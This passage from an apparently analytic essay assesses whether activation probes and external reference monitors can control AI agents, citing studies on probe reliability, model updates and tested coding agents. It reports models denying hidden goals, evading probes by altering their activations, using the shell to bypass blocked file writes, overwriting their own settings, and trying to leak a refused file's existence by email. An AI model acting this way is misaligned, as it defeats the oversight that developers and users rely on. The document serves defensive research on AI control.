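Reading activations can reveal a model's goal only if the goal is active during the run. A probe detected 94% of the Bird Labs model's false denials of its goal to business customers, with a false alarm rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free-tier customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free-tier customers may "believe" it has no such goal. They conclude that probing a model while a scheming character is inactive may reveal no risk.

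A monitor can still limit the effects of bad goals. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that monitors can hold a language model's observable behaviour to safety constraints even though nobody can verify its internal reasoning. For example, a gate can block unauthorized transfers whatever the agent's motive. The model and gate together then comply, but the model itself is unchanged and can make those transfers if someone runs it without the gate.

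## Whether activation monitors meet the requirements of a reference monitor

A reference monitor can hold back an agent with bad goals only if it checks every transfer, the agent can't alter it, and someone has established that it works. Anderson's requirements are therefore complete mediation, tamper resistance and verifiability. The code that computes a score from a model's activations does well on all three. But using that score as a monitor also depends on the assumption that a high score means the model is, for instance, writing a threat, and this assumption does poorly on each requirement.

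### Complete mediation

As with activation capping, code added at the chosen layer runs on every token, which gives an activation monitor an advantage over a monitor in an operating system. But the code must be present wherever the model runs, so if a company also serves the model from a second system without it, that copy has no monitor.

Besides running on every token, a probe for threats has to cover every way the network may represent a threat, just as Schneider's predicate Send has to cover every way to send a message. The network might represent a threat written in verse, or one split between two characters in a story, along a different direction or at a different layer than the threats in the training examples. In that case, the probe would run on those tokens but compute a low score.

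An engineer can at least test the list for Send. Sistla and colleagues generated random chains of file operations with known correct outcomes. A program carried out each step by a randomly chosen mechanism, such as an ordinary copy command, a pipeline or a direct transfer inside the kernel. The researchers then compared Tether's decisions and labels with the correct ones, and any difference pointed to a mechanism that Tether had handled incorrectly. Nobody can build this test for a probe, because it would need a list of the ways a network can represent a threat. A developer can vary the wording of threats instead, but that samples the ways to write a threat rather than the ways a network can represent one.

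Probes miss many harmful prompts, even ordinary ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on small open-weight models to recognize harmful prompts, and set each threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts raised an alarm. The probes detected 37% to 42% of the harmful prompts in one dataset and 70% to 83% in another, although their AUROCs were between 0.91 and 0.99. Some misses may have simpler causes than an unfamiliar representation. For example, the probes read an average over many tokens, and the datasets may contain borderline prompts.

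*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives clearer evidence that monitoring depends on how the network represents information. In its tests, a language model described activations in words, and a monitor raised an alarm whenever a probe confidently contradicted the description. The alarms were reliable, but the monitor caught only 27 of 733 cases because the activations encoded most of the relevant content too weakly for the probe to give a confident reading. Training the monitored model to encode this content more readably greatly improved coverage, though not for everything in the activations. A developer who controls training can therefore make a network easier to monitor, whereas an operating system has no such control over how its users' programs are written.

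### Tamper resistance

Schneider splits this requirement in two. The monitored program must not be able to change the automaton's state or transitions, and the monitor's input must correspond to what the program does.

A probe can easily meet the isolation part of the requirement. Its weights and threshold can sit in memory that the model's computation never writes to, and a model without tools can only produce tokens. An agent that can run commands on the machine hosting the monitor might be able to tamper with it, but a company can run the agent and the monitor on separate machines.

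Protecting the input is the harder half, because the network produces every number that the probe reads. A program also produces its own request to open a file, but it can't get a forbidden file by naming a permitted one, because the operating system opens the file named in the request. By contrast, many different activation vectors can lead to the same text, so a harmless-looking vector doesn't guarantee a harmless answer. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) found that some models can alter their activations to evade simple probes, though imperfectly.

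Reassuring evidence comes from *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could learn such control during a conversation from feedback about a monitor's score. Across eight open-weight models and six monitors, including one for deception, no model learned to lower a monitor's score, and only one learned to raise it. In a related test with other scores, seven of ten models showed no control, and the other three shifted the scores by at most 2 points on a 100-point scale. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that this ability might not yet threaten activation monitors, but that researchers need to track it as models evolve. None of their models had more than 32 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

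A misled probe does more damage if other checks depend on it, as in the two-stage systems of Anthropic and Google. Schneider warned about a similar hardware shortcut, which saves time by forwarding an event to the monitor only if the event would change the automaton's state. A program that corrupts this filter defeats the whole mechanism.

### Verifiability

The arithmetic of a linear probe is easily small enough to verify, as a reference monitor's must be. For a model with 8,000 numbers per vector, the probe consists of 8,001 numbers and a threshold, which a programmer can check in minutes, whereas Anderson's unverifiable supervisor had at least 200,000 instructions. Someone must also check that high scores accompany harmful text, and this depends on the billions of weights that produce the vector.

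Developers also have to retest a probe whenever its network changes, because earlier tests apply only to the network on which they were run. These changes are frequent, since developers compress networks to save memory, fine-tune them for new tasks and replace them with newer versions. A verified file check, by contrast, stays verified when a user installs new software, because its verification doesn't depend on the programs it controls.

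### Probes after a model update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (June 2026), Duan measured what happens to an unchanged probe when the model is updated. Duan used two open-weight models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion weights, and four kinds of probe, which detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that call for refusal. Duan trained five versions of each probe at each of six layers, froze them, and then applied twelve kinds of update to the models. Some combinations weren't available for the smaller model, which left 2,520 cases.

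Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, at lower precision. The others fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
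| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The type of probe mattered as much as the type of update. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information had a big drop, compared with 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Quantization caused no failures, so the published rates imply that fine-tuning made 43% of the probes for personal information unusable. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to handle personal information differently.

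The evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests because many of them overlap. Merging the LoRA matrices into the weights should barely change what a model computes, and the merged and unmerged versions failed in nearly the same cases. The five versions of each probe were also trained on overlapping samples of the same data. With only two models, the exact percentages may not apply to others, but the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appeared in both.

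Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information without destroying it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. This suggested a repair that needs no new labels:

1. run the same unlabelled texts through the old model and the updated one,
2. fit a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations onto the old ones,
3. apply the old probe to $A h$ instead of $h$.

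Duan tried this on 216 cases, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The standard was lenient, since regaining half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, but typical results were much better. The probes for personal information returned to an AUROC of about 0.86, the same as before the updates.

A probe can keep its AUROC and still stop working as an alarm, because an update can shift the scores past a fixed threshold without changing their ranking. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, harmful ones included, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold now flags 9% of harmless prompts.

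Shire and Kim looked for this effect in November, using public updates of open-weight models. They froze each probe and its threshold, which was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In 10 of 18 cases, the update at least doubled the false alarm rate. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another case, an update to Mistral-7B-Instruct cut the false alarm rate to about a twentieth of its earlier value, but also cut the share of harmful prompts detected from 74% to 37%. The AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in all 18 cases, so every probe still met Duan's criteria.

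Eight of the ten increases occurred when developers turned a base model, trained only to continue text, into one that follows instructions. This is a bigger change than most companies would make to a model whose probe was already in use. Among eight updates to models that already followed instructions, only two changed the false alarm rate by a factor of two or more. Prompt formatting may explain the difference instead, because the researchers formatted most of the prompts differently in the two groups.

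This problem is also easy to fix. The developer uses the updated model to rescore the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, then moves the threshold until it flags 1% of them. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim report the result, this brought the false alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Duan's repair can't replace this step, because with one common way of fitting the matrix, it left the false alarm rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case tested.

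Developers can also check whether a repair is needed. Shire and Kim estimated the new false alarm rate from just the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the stored harmless prompts. Across many layers, this check detected 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on AUROC. It correctly reported no such change in 90% of the other cases. Harmless prompts can't show how many harmful prompts the probe now misses, so developers need labelled harmful prompts to measure that.

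Probes can thus stay in use across updates if someone retests them after each one. The developer verifies a particular probe on a particular network, so the evidence no longer applies when either changes. Even while it applies, the evidence consists of test results on samples, which does not meet Anderson's requirement for tests whose completeness can be assured.

### The case for enforcement outside the model

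If a probe's meaning depends on the network it is supposed to control, a natural response is to control what the network can do instead of looking inside it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach to coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default: Agents as Operating Systems*. They reason that because a coding agent manages files, processes and network connections, security researchers should judge it as they would an operating system, with the language model as its processor. They went through 116 mechanisms from operating systems textbooks and found that agents had an equivalent for 11 and nothing at all for 65. Most of the 65 were protections, such as separate privilege levels for trusted and untrusted code.

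The audit also rates existing defences against Anderson's requirements. A rule in the prompt, such as "stay in this directory", fails all of them. The model may ignore the rule, an attacker's text enters through the same channel and can override it, and nobody can verify what a neural network will do with it. Only a mechanism outside the model can pass. Sandboxes, formal policy engines and a language for runtime constraints received full marks. The audit doesn't cover probes, but it gives only partial marks for verifiability to any monitor whose correctness depends on a model, as a probe's does.

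This position is attractive because the monitor needs little information about the model. A payment of $500 to a given account has the same effect whether the model was deceived, mistaken or scheming. A program can check the amount without estimating anything, and the check remains correct when the company replaces the model. Engineers who work on vehicles and drones have reached a similar view. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues against making the model the trusted core of such a system. In the design it favours, a learned controller operates the system under a runtime monitor, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the monitor detects a violation.

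At least one system claims to meet all of Anderson's requirements at the boundary between a model and its tools. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes the Agentic Reference Monitor, which

- is the only connection between the model and its tools, so every call passes through it,
- runs as a separate process, whose rules the agent can't modify,
- decides by fixed rules in about 910 lines of code, without asking a language model.

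The monitor records where each piece of data came from and which requests it refused, because an agent can learn from refusals. In one test, the monitor refused to let an agent read a file of passwords. The agent then tried to email someone that the file existed, which it could infer from the refusal. The monitor blocked the email, while a simpler version that tracked only returned data let it through.

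The evidence for this design is thin. Chinaei tested only three scenarios, all of them attacks, so the tests don't measure false alarms. The rule about refusals looks likely to cause many, because it treats the call after a refusal as influenced by that refusal and blocks it too. As the algorithm is written, this second block counts as a new refusal, so a single refusal seems to block every later call.

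### Three coding agents tested

Deployed agents are much further from the ideal. Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, connecting all three to the same language model. In some runs, they used a script to issue the tool calls so they could see what the software blocks regardless of the model. In others, the model chose its own actions, and they usually did five runs per setting.

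Complete mediation was the first requirement to fail. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project's folder, even in the mode that skips permission prompts, but the agent's shell, which runs arbitrary commands, didn't apply the same check. In all five runs with a real model, the model used the shell to write a file outside the folder, four times after the file tool had blocked it. Network access had the same gap, because the shell didn't apply the address check used by the tools for fetching web pages.

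The agents weren't tamper-resistant either. With permission prompts off, all three could overwrite their own settings files, though the researchers didn't test whether the changes took effect. When a user resumed a saved session, all three accepted a forged transcript entry as a message from the user.

Claude Code and Codex CLI can also have a language model review risky actions. When Li and colleagues made these reviews break down, the action stayed blocked in all ten combinations they tried. But both reviewers read text that the agent writes, and Codex CLI keeps the reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent can change. Li and colleagues didn't try to persuade a reviewer to approve something harmful.

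Some of these results depend on settings. In its stricter modes Codex CLI runs commands in a sandbox, and Claude Code asks the user. With only five runs, a result of five out of five is also compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. Still, the shell is a clear example of Schneider's problem with Send, because the designers checked one way of writing a file but not another.

The remedy is to enforce rules at a lower level, where all the routes meet. In *Stop Means Stop* (2026), the kernel refuses every network connection from a tool except one to the monitor. The paper states that this doesn't cover effects that leave by other routes, such as a shared file that another program acts on. *Kairos* (2026) places the monitor where all of the agent's input and output crosses into the host system, so coverage doesn't depend on which tool the agent uses. Tether traces a command's requests to the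 operating system for the same reason.

Monitoring at a lower level makes it harder to keep the monitor small. The 910 lines of the Agentic Reference Monitor are enough only if every action is a well-described tool call. To handle arbitrary commands, Sistla and colleagues have to trust the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the temporary file system, the network proxy and the code that translates requests into actions, as well as the proof checker and its compiler.

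### Harm that no tool call reveals

Even a perfect monitor at this boundary would miss harm in the meaning of a text. For example, a developer might ask an agent to write a login page, and the agent might add a flaw that lets one particular password open every account. The agent has permission to write to that file and uses the proper tool. Sistla and colleagues put such purely semantic attacks outside Tether's scope because the attacks break no data-flow rule. They argue that no formal guardrail could prevent these attacks without making the agent less useful.

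Intent causes the same difficulty. Deleting a folder may be what the user wanted or may be sabotage, but the request to the operating system is identical either way. *Kairos* acknowledges that whether an effect is authorized often depends on intent that the monitor can't specify in advance, so a monitor that must answer yes or no will either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through.

Companies and researchers use probes to detect these harms, as well as dangerous advice given in conversation without a tool call. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* lists misuse, planted instructions and deceptive behaviour as targets of existing activation monitors. Kramár and colleagues cite research in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read text.

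However, this reply only partly supports activation monitors, because it shows that something has to judge meaning, and a language model that reads the text can do that too. The case for monitoring activations is stronger where the text doesn't reveal the problem, as when a model denies a hidden goal in the same words an honest model would use, or where having a second model read everything would cost too much.

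### What a combination would cover

The two monitors fail in different places, so a developer can gain by running both.

| Harm | Monitor on tool calls and system requests | Monitor on activations |
|---|---|---|
| A payment above a fixed limit | prevents it | not needed |
| A confidential file sent to an outsider | prevents it on every route it covers | may detect the intention |
| Dangerous advice in a conversation | no event to block | may detect it |
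| A deliberate flaw in code the agent may write | allows it | may detect it |
| A secret revealed by the choice between two permitted messages | allows it | can't establish it from one run |

Every "may" in the last column is subject to the probe's miss rate, and the entries in the middle column depend on complete mediation. If the probe misses a flaw in a file that the agent is allowed to edit, the flaw gets past both checks.

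The developer should also combine the probe with the other rules so that it can add restrictions but never lift them. Tether's policy language supports this by letting one policy require another. Sistla and colleagues proved that whatever the required policy denies stays denied, regardless of any other rules. If the limits on payments and data are a required policy, a rule based on a probe can't loosen them, so a fooled probe can at worst fail to add protection.

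Adding a probe can also increase false alarms. A probe that stopped 1% of harmless runs could raise Tether's false alarm rate from 2.3% to as much as 3.3%. The developer can make false alarms less disruptive by having an alarm restrict the agent's permissions instead of ending the run. After an alarm, the agent could still read and edit files in its own folder, but would need the user's approval to send or delete anything. A harmless run that does neither would then finish normally despite the false alarm.
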